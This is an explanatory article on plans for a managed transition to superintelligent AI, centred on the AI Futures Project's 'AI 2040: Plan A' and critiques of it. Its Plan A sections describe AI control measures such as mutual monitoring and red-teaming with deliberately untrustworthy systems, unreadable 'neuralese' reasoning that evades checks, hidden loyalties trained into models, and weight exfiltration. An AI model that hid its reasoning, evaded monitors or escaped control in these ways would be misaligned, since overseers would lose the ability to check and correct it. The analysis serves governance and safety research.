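# A managed transition to superintelligent AI: plans, pace and institutions

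## What a managed transition is and how scenario planning studies it

In a managed transition to superintelligent AI, institutions deliberately set the pace and stages of the move from today's AI systems to far more capable ones, and keep the power to halt it. The institutions might be governments, international bodies, AI companies bound by an agreement, or some mix of these. Several of the largest AI organisations now treat human-level AI as a goal for the coming decade. People who favour a managed transition doubt that laws, labour markets and safety research can keep up if those organisations go as fast as they can. Nobody has carried out such a transition, so people often study it through scenarios, which are written descriptions of futures that might happen or that someone would like to happen.

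### The terms of the debate

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define it more strictly in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, as AI that outperforms large organised groups of experts. By their rough standard, a superintelligence would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

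Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by RAND staff, defines it as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The median person cannot do a tax lawyer's job, so a system could plausibly meet the first definition well before the second.

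Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. It attracts regulators because they can count chips more easily than they can measure capability. Sarma and colleagues still think limits on compute are crude, since the same amount can yield different capabilities and developers can game a threshold. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of compute from three trends. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. These multiply to 11.25, which the researchers round down to a tenfold yearly gain. Under a complete freeze on new chips, the threefold gain from algorithms could continue, but it might not, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

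Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next, progress could accelerate rapidly, which is called an intelligence explosion. In the extreme mathematical version, the growth rate rises with the level already reached, and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. Real systems run into limits long before that, and the curve flattens into an S shape. Genewein and colleagues say that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows where its curve would start to flatten.

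Genewein and colleagues give four examples of what AI systems can do in late 2026. The systems have produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. They have also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Three of these four examples rest on OpenAI's own publications, and Genewein and colleagues say such feats are possible only at steep cost. They conservatively estimate that the cost is falling at least fourfold a year, so a billion-dollar workload would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. They think neither AGI nor superintelligence has arrived yet, because current models exceed people in many respects but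 are not general enough.

### What makes a transition managed

A transition counts as managed here if someone with the authority to set its pace does so, development moves in stages with conditions for entering each one, and those in charge can stop for as long as a condition remains unmet.

Outsiders must be able to observe the conditions. Sarma and colleagues suggest two conditions under which governments should revise their plans: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A managed transition would require a stronger response, such as a pause until a safety test succeeds. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, is a plan of this general kind.

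In a race, by contrast, each developer's pace depends on what its rivals are doing, and a developer that stops alone falls behind. A permanent ban includes the power to stop and needs much the same inspectors as a managed transition, but it has no later stages, so its supporters don't have to say what evidence would justify going on.

Unplanned gradual change is harder to tell apart from a managed transition because it can be just as slow. But nobody chose the slow pace, and nobody can restore it if it ends. Unplanned change may also be good enough. Genewein and colleagues accept that AI could turn out to be a "normal technology", a phrase they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with effects that are no larger than the internet's and that arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. If so, much of what a managed transition requires would bring little benefit for the effort.

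### Two speeds

How fast AI capability grows in laboratories is a separate question from how fast AI spreads into actual use across firms, sectors and countries, which economists call diffusion, though people often confuse the two. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, the date when widely used products include it, and the date when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

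"Takeoff", the standard word for the speed of the transition, has two meanings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called it fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or more. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measured it by economic growth. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that slow takeoff would mean far faster growth than any on record. Progress inside a laboratory could be fast by Bostrom's measure while world output barely changed.

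Past evidence on diffusion is mixed. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, though signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a firm's operations around one. Some researchers also expect that, unlike electric motors, a sufficiently capable AI system would help to install itself.

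Which controls would work depends on how fast capability grows and how fast it diffuses. If capability grows fast but diffusion is slow, employment figures would show little disruption, outsiders would see little until a company released something, and any measure to slow development would have to operate inside the laboratories. If capability grows slowly but firms adopt it quickly, the strain would fall on workers, schools and courts. Halting the training of new models would do little to relieve that strain, because the systems causing it would already be in use. Sarma and colleagues therefore want safety and security measures to follow what AI systems can do, but think labour and education policy can wait for observed economic effects.

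### Scenario planning, from RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, used scenarios during the Cold War to think about nuclear war, which had no track record to extrapolate from. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell knew his approach and tried it on business in the early 1970s. Wack, who ran Shell's team, gives the fullest first-hand account in *Scenarios* (1985). He argued that forecasts usually work, because the world usually changes little, but fail at the large shifts for which a company most needs them.

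Shell's early scenarios were not much use either. A French exercise combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the liberalisation of the French oil market, into four futures that only restated what everyone already knew was uncertain. A set for the whole company was better designed, but top managers still could not act on it. The team made progress when it asked which outcomes were already determined. Wack compares these to the flood that is certain to follow downstream within days of heavy rain on the upper Ganges. The team examined each oil-producing country and found that Iran's reserves would shrink relative to its output in every scenario, so Iran would have reason to stop expanding production and seek higher prices.

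By Wack's account, Shell's management was ready for the 1973 oil crisis but not for its timing, since the company-wide scenarios had put the rise in producers' taxes at a renegotiation due in 1975. Shell (2013) repeats the claim in a history of its own programme, while Harvard Business Review (2013) says more cautiously that the planners had foreseen the decade's turmoil "to some extent". This founding success story of scenario planning is fairly weak evidence for the method, because it concerns one company, comes largely from people with a stake in the method, and includes no comparison with a similar firm that planned differently. Wack's own chronology also shows that before Shell took up scenarios in 1971, its long-range studies had already concluded that the oil market would turn in the sellers' favour. The scenarios seem to have added a way to make managers take that conclusion seriously.

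### Forecasts, explorations and recommendations

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability, and events can prove it wrong. An exploratory scenario describes a possible future so that people can test plans against it, and its author need not think it likely. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), leaves all UK government action out of its five futures so that officials can insert a policy into each one and see how well it works. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (existential risk), from the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends the same practice for AI governance on the grounds that neither expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions about AI.

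Choosing a set of scenarios takes a lot of judgement. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a project by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, adopt a binding restriction on AI development. The answers can be combined in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into roughly ten types. It left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. The team said it did not consider these worlds unlikely, but it found worlds with misuse more relevant to policy. The share of remaining scenarios that end badly is therefore not an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is.

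A prescriptive scenario tests a recommended policy by describing what would happen if someone carried it out. *AI 2040* is an example. The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote it, calls it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but acknowledges that it also makes predictions. The scenario assumes that the policy is adopted and predicts the effects, so a critic can grant the assumption and still dispute every prediction.

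### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by writing a detailed, plausible scenario in which it succeeds, repeatedly asking what happens next, and looking for where the story becomes implausible. Unlike scenario planning, which compares many futures, scenario scrutiny tests a single plan.

One of its examples is the aim of beating China to AGI, which leaves open what the United States would do with a one-year lead while China builds its own. Another is retraining displaced workers, which makes sense if automation creates new jobs for people but much less sense if AI can do those jobs as well. Legal liability for AI companies also does badly, at least in a scenario where a developer distrusts its own most powerful system and a rival is two months behind, because the prospect of lawsuits would hardly determine whether the developer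 switches the system off. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could fairly answer that this is the wrong scenario for judging liability. The group accepts that answer, since part of the purpose is to make people say which future they have in mind.

The most convincing example comes from the group's own drafting. The group wanted the United States and China in its scenario to agree on a pause before AI became superhuman at programming. A robust agreement would need verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping its word, and much of the technology for that did not exist. So the writers added a crash programme on verification earlier in the story, and doing so also changed their real policy priorities.

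The test also requires the writer to ask whether each government and company in the story is acting in its own interest. A reader commented on the post that governments often don't, and gave Donald Trump's tariffs as an example. The AI Futures Project allows departures from self-interest if the writer explains them, but this only helps with departures the writer can foresee.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. The group compares a successful scenario to the blueprint in a bid for a building contract, which is a reason to consider the bid but not to accept it. A pass is also weaker evidence because the people who choose the policy usually choose the assumptions about the world in which it has to work. It means much more if hostile readers could change those assumptions.

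### Why a detailed story misleads

People tend to judge an event more likely if they can easily picture it. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic, and the AI Futures Project admits that writing a scenario can have this effect on the writer. Yet each detail added to a scenario lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, or at best leaves it unchanged. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns of a related error, anchoring, in which a first estimate becomes the basis for all later ones, and considers it more likely when planners rely on a single scenario.

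Take a plan that needs ten steps to succeed, each with a probability of 80%, and assume that the steps are independent, so that success at one says nothing about the others. Two steps both succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For five steps the figure is about 33%, and for all ten it is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. A reader who nodded at every step would probably have guessed a good deal higher. Even at 90% per step the plan as a whole succeeds only about 35% of the time.

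The 11% figure assumes that the ten steps are independent. If one underlying cause, such as relations between Washington and Beijing, drives all of them, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the combined probability could be close to 80%. It could also be below 11% if success at some steps makes others harder. Backups can also raise the probability. If each step has an alternative that also works 80% of the time, independently of the original, the step fails only when both do, which is 4% of the time. All ten steps then succeed with probability 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. A low probability for the exact story therefore doesn't refute the plan behind it. But a narrative seldom makes clear which details the plan depends on, so a critic has to work that out before multiplying any probabilities.

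### The evidence available

Scenarios are one of several kinds of evidence about a managed transition. None is a controlled test, since there is only one world to attempt it in. A detailed plan can reveal missing steps and contradictions, but it gives little idea of how likely governments are to adopt it. Exercises in which officials act out a crisis can show who lacks authority or information, though the players have nothing real to lose. Economic models are used to calculate how fast automation would speed up further automation under stated assumptions, and they are most useful for identifying which assumptions the answer depends on.

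Measurements of automation show what has already happened in particular sectors, and they soon go out of date. Conceptual arguments can show that a danger is possible, for instance that people could lose their influence through slow as well as sudden change, but not how probable it is. Historical cases are real outcomes, but they all involve technologies that could not do research on their own successors. The attempts to slow AI development in 2026 come closest to direct evidence, because real companies and governments had money and power at stake. There have been only a few such attempts, and they show how institutions behave while AI falls short of superintelligence and the harder decisions are still to come.

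## Plan A: a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026, is the most detailed prescriptive scenario for a managed transition so far. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it as a year-by-year story, with more than a dozen supplements explaining how the plan would work. They think that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, and that the companies have no adequate plan for controlling them. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

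In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open research questions, Larsen (2026) says that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much depth. That depth makes Plan A unusually easy to criticise, because a critic can point to the step that fails.

The scenario is a recommendation, though the AI Futures Project thinks it plausible enough to aim for. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the American government in the scenario makes only good decisions. All other governments behave naturally, and try to thwart the United States when they have reason to.

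Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, their individual estimates of its chance range from 3% to 15%. They also estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the first range is the chance that the deal is signed, and the risk of failure is the same every year, the chance of a healthy agreement in 2040 is between 1.5% and 7%. The plan can still be the best one available, but the later stages of the scenario are very unlikely by its authors' own estimates.

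### From the 2029 deal to 2040

In the scenario, a series of alarming AI models in the late 2020s convinces the American government that it cannot control events while the race continues. Its analysts also warn that if it slows down alone, China will take the lead. So the president proposes a joint regime, and China agrees. According to Alexander, China might agree because its leaders have the same worries about disruption and loss of control, and because an enforced tie would improve their position in a race they are losing.

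The deal comes in 2029 and begins with a pause in training new models. For about six months, the two governments ban all compute-intensive AI research. People can still use existing models, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese trade-press summary.

Under Plan A, most of the world's states have joined a consortium to oversee AI development by 2030. The other members accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander describes them as observers with some say but no vote. He thinks the deal could work without them, since no third country can do much in AI on its own.

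Training then resumes under a capability cap. The existing American and Chinese companies still build the models, but only in monitored data centres, and the two governments raise the cap together. By 2035 the best systems match top human experts, AI does about 85% of all work, and growth rates and public payments are correspondingly high.

From 2035 to 2039 the cap stays where it is. Plan A sets it at this level because such systems would still resemble today's, so today's alignment methods might roughly work on them. These methods are meant to make an AI reliably pursue the aims people intend. If they fail, the fallback is control, which means preventing an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. Alexander describes guarded data centres in which AI systems from rival companies and countries monitor one another and report anything suspicious to people. Security teams test the defences with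 systems they have deliberately made untrustworthy. These measures would not contain a superintelligence. Their purpose is to get tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work from systems that people can still contain.

Under the plan, governments give AI the final say over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, which includes nuclear weapons, around 2040, once developers can reliably train honest and altruistic systems and check that they have succeeded. People keep control of ordinary policy. Moving on to superintelligence also requires an alignment method that provably works for systems far beyond the human level. In the scenario this happens soon after the handover, but Alexander says that timing is only for the sake of the story. If the trusted AI systems said they needed until 2100, he would give them that long.

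Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why the handover itself can't wait that long. Arms-control agreements rarely last. START and its successor, between Russia and the United States, lasted a few decades before the successor was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that had hidden some of its chips would eventually become dangerous. Better hardware and algorithms would eventually let a university-sized machine do what now takes a data centre the size of a city. Alexander concludes that the deal must deliver what people want from it within a decade or two.

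This puts pressure on whoever certifies the systems around 2040. They will know that the agreement is more than ten years old and has survived despite roughly even odds of failing. Because they will have strong reasons to decide that the condition for moving on has been met, the condition will mean less.

### Finding the chips and watching them

The deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. It begins by controlling the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, among them Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel and China's SMIC, can manufacture them. The two governments order all of these firms to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors into the factories to check that they comply.

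Next, the governments register the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, which makes them hard to hide. Investigators can trace many of the others through chip companies' sales records. The group estimates that these methods would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Owners then move the registered chips into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it.

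*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, but they would need physical access. A mechanism on the chip could instead report its location remotely, which is less intrusive but depends on more advanced technology.

No one can tell what a chip is computing from its location alone. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, makes a broader version of this point against treating AI as a class of weapons. It argues that arms control works by counting things and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over chips, factories and talent.

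Plan A partly answers this, because once the chips are counted, the auditors monitor what the chips do. But this depends on monitoring equipment that does not exist yet. Alexander says the equipment would take one to two years to get ready, and he has recommended grants to organisations working on it.

The plan divides data centres into two kinds. Inference centres run finished models, so they host chatbots and most commercial AI. They accept any request but may release only the verified output of an approved model. Research centres allow training and experiments, and need much closer supervision because an intelligence explosion could begin there. AI systems that do AI research run only in research centres. Systems that do hazardous work elsewhere, such as designing chip-making machinery or studying engineered pandemics, must keep a record of what they do.

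### Public research without public weights

Under what the group calls total research transparency, the public can see nearly all AI research as it happens, including code, algorithms and experiments. The main exception is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copied them could run the model. Activations, some training data and some training settings also stay secret.

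Each research centre keeps this secret material in a database that no person can look at directly, and everything else in a second database. Outsiders can request anything in the second database, and whatever leaves the centre also goes into a public archive. To stop anyone smuggling out the weights, the centre limits all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and auctions the capacity. Members of the public can also buy computing time at the centre and run experiments on the latest models, with the same access as a company's own researchers.

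Alexander says that copying the weights through such a channel would take decades, which seems too optimistic for models of moderate size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is two terabytes, and a thief using the whole channel could copy it in 23 days. Copying would take decades if the model were several hundred times larger, or if the thief could hide the weights in only a small part of the traffic. The public archive probably protects the weights as much as the speed limit does, because the thief would have to send them in full view of everyone reading it.

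The main argument for publishing so much is that it would improve regulation. Officials who must decide whether a model is safe currently have to ask company employees, who have money at stake, because hardly anyone else knows enough. Publication would let outside researchers check each safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It would also make it much harder for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty into a model.

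Publication would also change what companies want to invent. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of deception. A system that reasoned in strings of numbers, often called neuralese, might be more capable but would be much harder to check. Today each company has reason to research neuralese in case a rival develops it first. If every discovery became public immediately, a company that adopted neuralese would give up the ability to check its models for an advantage its rivals would share.

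The group acknowledges that small or secret projects would learn from the published research, which could help them catch up. Its very rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication. That would fall to about 47% if researchers worked inside a security boundary that only reports and people could leave, and to about 14% if nobody could leave or send anything out. The group accepts the higher leakage because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects, and because it doubts that anyone could keep algorithms from a determined state anyway.

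Publication is also hard to undo, because if people changed their minds about secrecy in 2034, everyone would still have the algorithms already published. An agreement that has to survive ten years of surprises should probably begin with measures its members can reverse. The best counterargument is that the consortium could still forbid licensed developers to use a published algorithm, but that ban wouldn't stop unlicensed developers from using it.

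### More chips instead of better algorithms

A developer can make AI more capable by using more compute or by finding algorithms that use it better. After 2030, Plan A relies mainly on compute for capability gains. Researchers are allowed to keep looking for better algorithms, but they must publish what they find, and the consortium decides which ones developers may use.

The reasoning is that inspectors can see chips, but a researcher can memorise an algorithm and take it elsewhere. A secret project could benefit from leaked algorithms but could not copy a data centre. More compute also lets developers get greater capability from large models that reason in readable text, so they have less need for neuralese, which people can't read.

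Suppose China signs the deal and then hides as many chips as it can, which is 1.5% of its stock. If China held about 8% of the world's compute before the deal, the hidden chips would make up roughly 0.12% of the world total. Inspectors in the factories would make it hard to obtain more. To match what China's whole stock could do when the deal was signed, a project using the hidden chips would have to run them about 67 times as efficiently.

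If algorithms provide a threefold gain each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the project would get there in just under four years. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. That is a harder target, so the two figures don't conflict, but the longer one is much more plausible if algorithmic progress slows sharply both inside and outside the project.

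By the same calculation, the United States could hide 1.5% of its chips. That would be ten times as many as China could hide, because the United States held about 80% of the world's compute before the deal. Discussion of the plan mostly concerns Chinese cheating, but Chinese negotiators would presumably worry about American cheating.

A secret project that built a smarter AI would still have to use it to gain power. If the project used the AI to build robots and factories, other countries would probably notice and could bomb them. The group also expects that by 2040, better lie detectors and monitoring would make governments very confident that no secret project existed. But it calls its modelling uncertain and says its members disagreed about this subject while writing.

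A breakthrough that needed little compute would undermine all these estimates. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* raises the possibility that a secret project could develop a brain-like design. The reply is that such sudden improvements have been rare at compute levels far below the frontier, and would be more worrying if something in Plan A greatly increased the effort going into finding them. The plan seems to do this, since it has enormous numbers of expert-level AI systems doing research from the mid-2030s. The monitors could forbid these systems to work on low-compute designs, but only in monitored data centres.

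### Mutually assured compute destruction

If one side breaks the deal openly, the other needs a way to respond before the offender can finish an intelligence explosion. Plan A provides one through mutually assured compute destruction. Each country puts nearly all its data centres where its rival can destroy them, and its chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted permission from that rival. In the scenario, as Tom Davidson describes it in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, American data centres are in Mongolia, within reach of China, and Chinese ones are in Canada, within reach of the United States. If China detected an American violation, it would stop sending permissions and destroy the data centres in Mongolia.

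Each country also keeps some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach. These reserves roughly preserve the balance of compute from before the deal, so a country that broke the agreement should end up with no more than it had at the start.

The arrangement is necessary because the world keeps accumulating compute under the plan. Davidson compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. On his reading of the group's figures, the world's stock of compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Each hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times as fast, for a total of about 625 times by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two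 weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

These figures come from extrapolating one rule across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, and nobody has observed an intelligence explosion at any level. The 2040 figure in particular could be far off. But the objection holds even if the errors are large, because a speed-up of even 50 times would leave about a week to react. Algorithms would also accumulate along with compute. Any country that stopped obeying could use the ones the consortium had published but banned, and by then many more countries and companies would have enough chips to do so.

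How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without the deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction were 10% and compute shortages would prevent an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to prevent. According to ITmedia, the authors put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–30%. That is far closer to Davidson's second case, although the authors expect an explosion if nobody intervenes.

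### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Davidson doubts that the threat of destruction would solve the problem. Detection could take days, and the intelligence explosion might be over by then. The offender could interfere with the monitoring and send its model weights and discoveries elsewhere before the missiles arrived. It might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and sent troops to defend the data centres.

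A third strong party would make the deal harder to enforce. If Europe caught up, it would presumably have some data centres within China's reach and others within America's. The United States would then depend on China to enforce the deal against Europe, and China and Europe could cheat together.

Davidson's greatest concern is that the injured side would choose not to act. He argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate, works against Plan A. China would hesitate to destroy American data centres if it knew that America would then destroy China's. Destroying data centres alone would also not be enough, because an offender with intact chip factories and robots would quickly rebuild. The plan therefore makes sure that each side can destroy the other's factories and robots too. By then these would make up most of the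 physical economy, so to act, a government would have to destroy most of its own physical economy along with its rival's.

The threat is also less credible from China than from the United States. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%, while the chips in storage are divided 80%, 8% and 12%. Destruction would therefore increase America's lead over China from less than double to tenfold. China's leaders would know that retaliating against American cheating would damage their own position, whereas American retaliation against Chinese cheating would restore America's old lead. An American government that regretted the deal might even see some benefit in a breakdown, though it would ruin the economy.

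Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could order the strikes when they detected a violation, without waiting for people to decide. This might restore the threat's credibility, but it conflicts with the rest of the plan. Governments are supposed to keep AI from controlling weapons until around 2040, when researchers can show that it is trustworthy, but automatic retaliation would have to be in place years earlier.

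He leans instead towards starting with a ban on new chips and chip factories, while capability increases slowly and under supervision through better algorithms. This policy would be easier to reverse. If algorithms turned out to be the more dangerous route, governments could allow more chips, although this would take a while. Destroying chips that had already been built would be very hard. The drawbacks are that developers would reach neuralese sooner, with less capable AI systems to help make it safe, and that algorithms leak to secret projects much more easily than chips do.

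Larsen concedes some of this in the *Plan A* post, which describes a version of the plan that limits capability mainly by limiting compute and says this version might be easier to enforce. But hidden chips would also matter more under that version. A secret stock of 100,000 chips might give its owner little advantage while licensed data centres kept growing, but much more if everyone else had stopped building. Davidson isn't sure which route is safer, and he remains sympathetic to Plan A overall. On the evidence so far, his argument for starting with the reversible option seems stronger than the case for starting with chips, provided that secret projects are as hard to run as the group believes.

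### How much surveillance the plan needs

A system that tracks every AI chip could easily turn into one that tracks what everyone does with a computer. The plan sets some limits by letting operators run AI models for most commercial uses without recording conversations, provided the models are somewhat behind the most capable ones. The records cover hazardous work and frontier systems. In the 2030s, however, governments also confine AI-assisted industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor, so supervision extends well beyond data centres.

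Home computers are a harder problem because, as algorithms improve, training a dangerous model takes less hardware, and inspectors would eventually have to search ordinary buildings. Alexander accepts this in Astral Codex Ten. He argues that a few easy measures could delay the problem, but that preventing it entirely could require measures that look authoritarian or slowing the whole economy. He therefore thinks the world should finish what it needs the deal for before the problem becomes urgent.

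Readers have argued about when that would be. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten notes that the plan mentions limits on consumer chips only as a response to very fast growth in household demand for compute, and thinks economic data would give clear warning of such growth.

Alexander's answer is reasonable as long as the schedule holds. If alignment research is still unfinished in the 2040s, governments would have to choose between intrusive searches and an agreement they could no longer enforce. The plan's supporters would then have the strongest reasons to accept the surveillance they had hoped to avoid.

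### Transparency without the rest of the deal

Some of Plan A, such as research transparency, might be worth having even if the US and China never agree to a treaty or a pause. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the public has an interest in knowing how developers train AI systems, because people use them every day and leave more and more decisions to them. Governments and armed forces may also come to depend on these systems, and full transparency would make it much harder for a company to build a secret loyalty into one.

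Cotra acknowledges that full publication would force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up immensely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited arrangement in which independent auditors see information that is withheld from the public, and describes METR's job as building a prototype of it.

Auditing is much more likely to happen than full publication, but it loses some of the benefits. A company that expected to keep its discoveries to itself would again have reason to look into neuralese, and perhaps to persuade the auditors that it was safe. A small team of overworked auditors would also be easier to fool than thousands of strangers reading the records. On the other hand, a company that must publish every embarrassing test result may decide not to run the test, and confidential auditing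 avoids that problem. For the next few years, the realistic alternative to auditing is voluntary disclosure, and auditing is clearly better.

### The doubt that leaders would agree

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed for the good of humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group had aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something compelling.

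Friedman objects more sharply that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. The group's own method, scenario scrutiny, requires a plausible story. Plan A applies that standard to China but exempts the United States. It declares the exemption openly, but the United States is probably the actor whose consent is hardest to get, because it is ahead and under the plan it would publish its companies' algorithms and let China nearly catch up in compute.

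Davidson is sympathetic but shares the worry that if the deal broke down in the 2030s and nobody carried out the destruction, China would be in a far better position to win the race than it is today. NIPP is more hostile to slowdowns in general, and concludes that China benefits when everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. Plan A's inspections are meant to prevent this, so NIPP's argument applies mainly to a deal that governments could not verify.

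A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post objects that the story depends on political leaders having adopted the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028. They would have to link AI policy to rivalry with China, and the reader says most politicians treat the two as separate matters. The reader also asks why a frightened American government would leave the technology in private hands. It could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president power over industry, or nationalise the companies, and voters who dislike AI companies might well prefer that to a complicated treaty.

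Kokotajlo's case for Plan A's political chances is that an American president will eventually panic about AI, and he hopes that ideas like Plan A will already be part of public debate by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report that draws on the Washington Post. Governments do sometimes adopt ideas in a crisis that they would have dismissed a year earlier, but they tend to adopt the parts that are quick and easy to explain, and Plan A's safeguards are neither. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects that most people will never read the plan and will reduce it to a few sentences, such as "slow AI down and make a deal with China". A president who acted on that summary might sign a treaty before anyone had built the means to verify it.

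### Institutions that do not exist yet

Even with willing leaders, the plan needs a good deal of new machinery:

- A joint American and Chinese authority that licenses chip buyers, keeps the register of existing chips and has inspectors in the factories. Alexander says restrictions on chip sales already provide something similar, but the two countries do not enforce them together.
- An inspectorate for data centres, with monitoring equipment that nobody has finished developing. Its staff would have to judge whether a discrepancy was a clerical error or the first sign of a secret project, and both governments would have to believe them.
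- A consortium of states that sets the capability cap and decides which published algorithms developers may use.
- Evaluators who can tell when a system has reached the cap, and who can later judge whether alignment research has succeeded well enough to justify the handover.
- Operators for the research centres, who would sort secret material from public, run the auction of outgoing data and supervise outside researchers.
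- A warning and retaliation system that can confirm a violation within hours. Host countries would have to agree that a foreign power may destroy buildings on their soil.
- Inspectors for the special economic zones.
- National laws that compel companies to publish their research, and courts able to hear their complaints.

The consortium is the least developed of these. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that the deal has no actual decision procedures. The two governments raise the cap together, which presumably gives each a veto, so a disagreement over a safety case would leave the cap unchanged. That is the safer default, but the deadlock could last for years while the hidden chips, improving hardware and ageing treaty weakened the deal. By 2040 the other members would also hold 45% of the world's compute, more than either the United States or China, but would still have some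 influence and no vote.

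## Rival plans, from a halt to an unmanaged race

Plan A needs Washington and Beijing to sign a deal and then keep adjusting it together for a decade. Some rival plans involve a stricter agreement, while others involve none. Under an international halt, a coalition of states would forbid progress towards superintelligence, inspect data centres to enforce the ban, and lift it only when researchers could show that continuing was safe. States could also hold one another back without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any project that got too far ahead. In a centralised national project, one government would try to build superintelligence first and then decide who else could have it. In the light-touch plan, companies would keep developing AI under ordinary law, and superintelligence would come whenever one of them managed to build it.

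### A treaty to halt development

The most detailed proposal for a halt is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set it out article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with notes on the arms-control treaties they borrowed from. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry.

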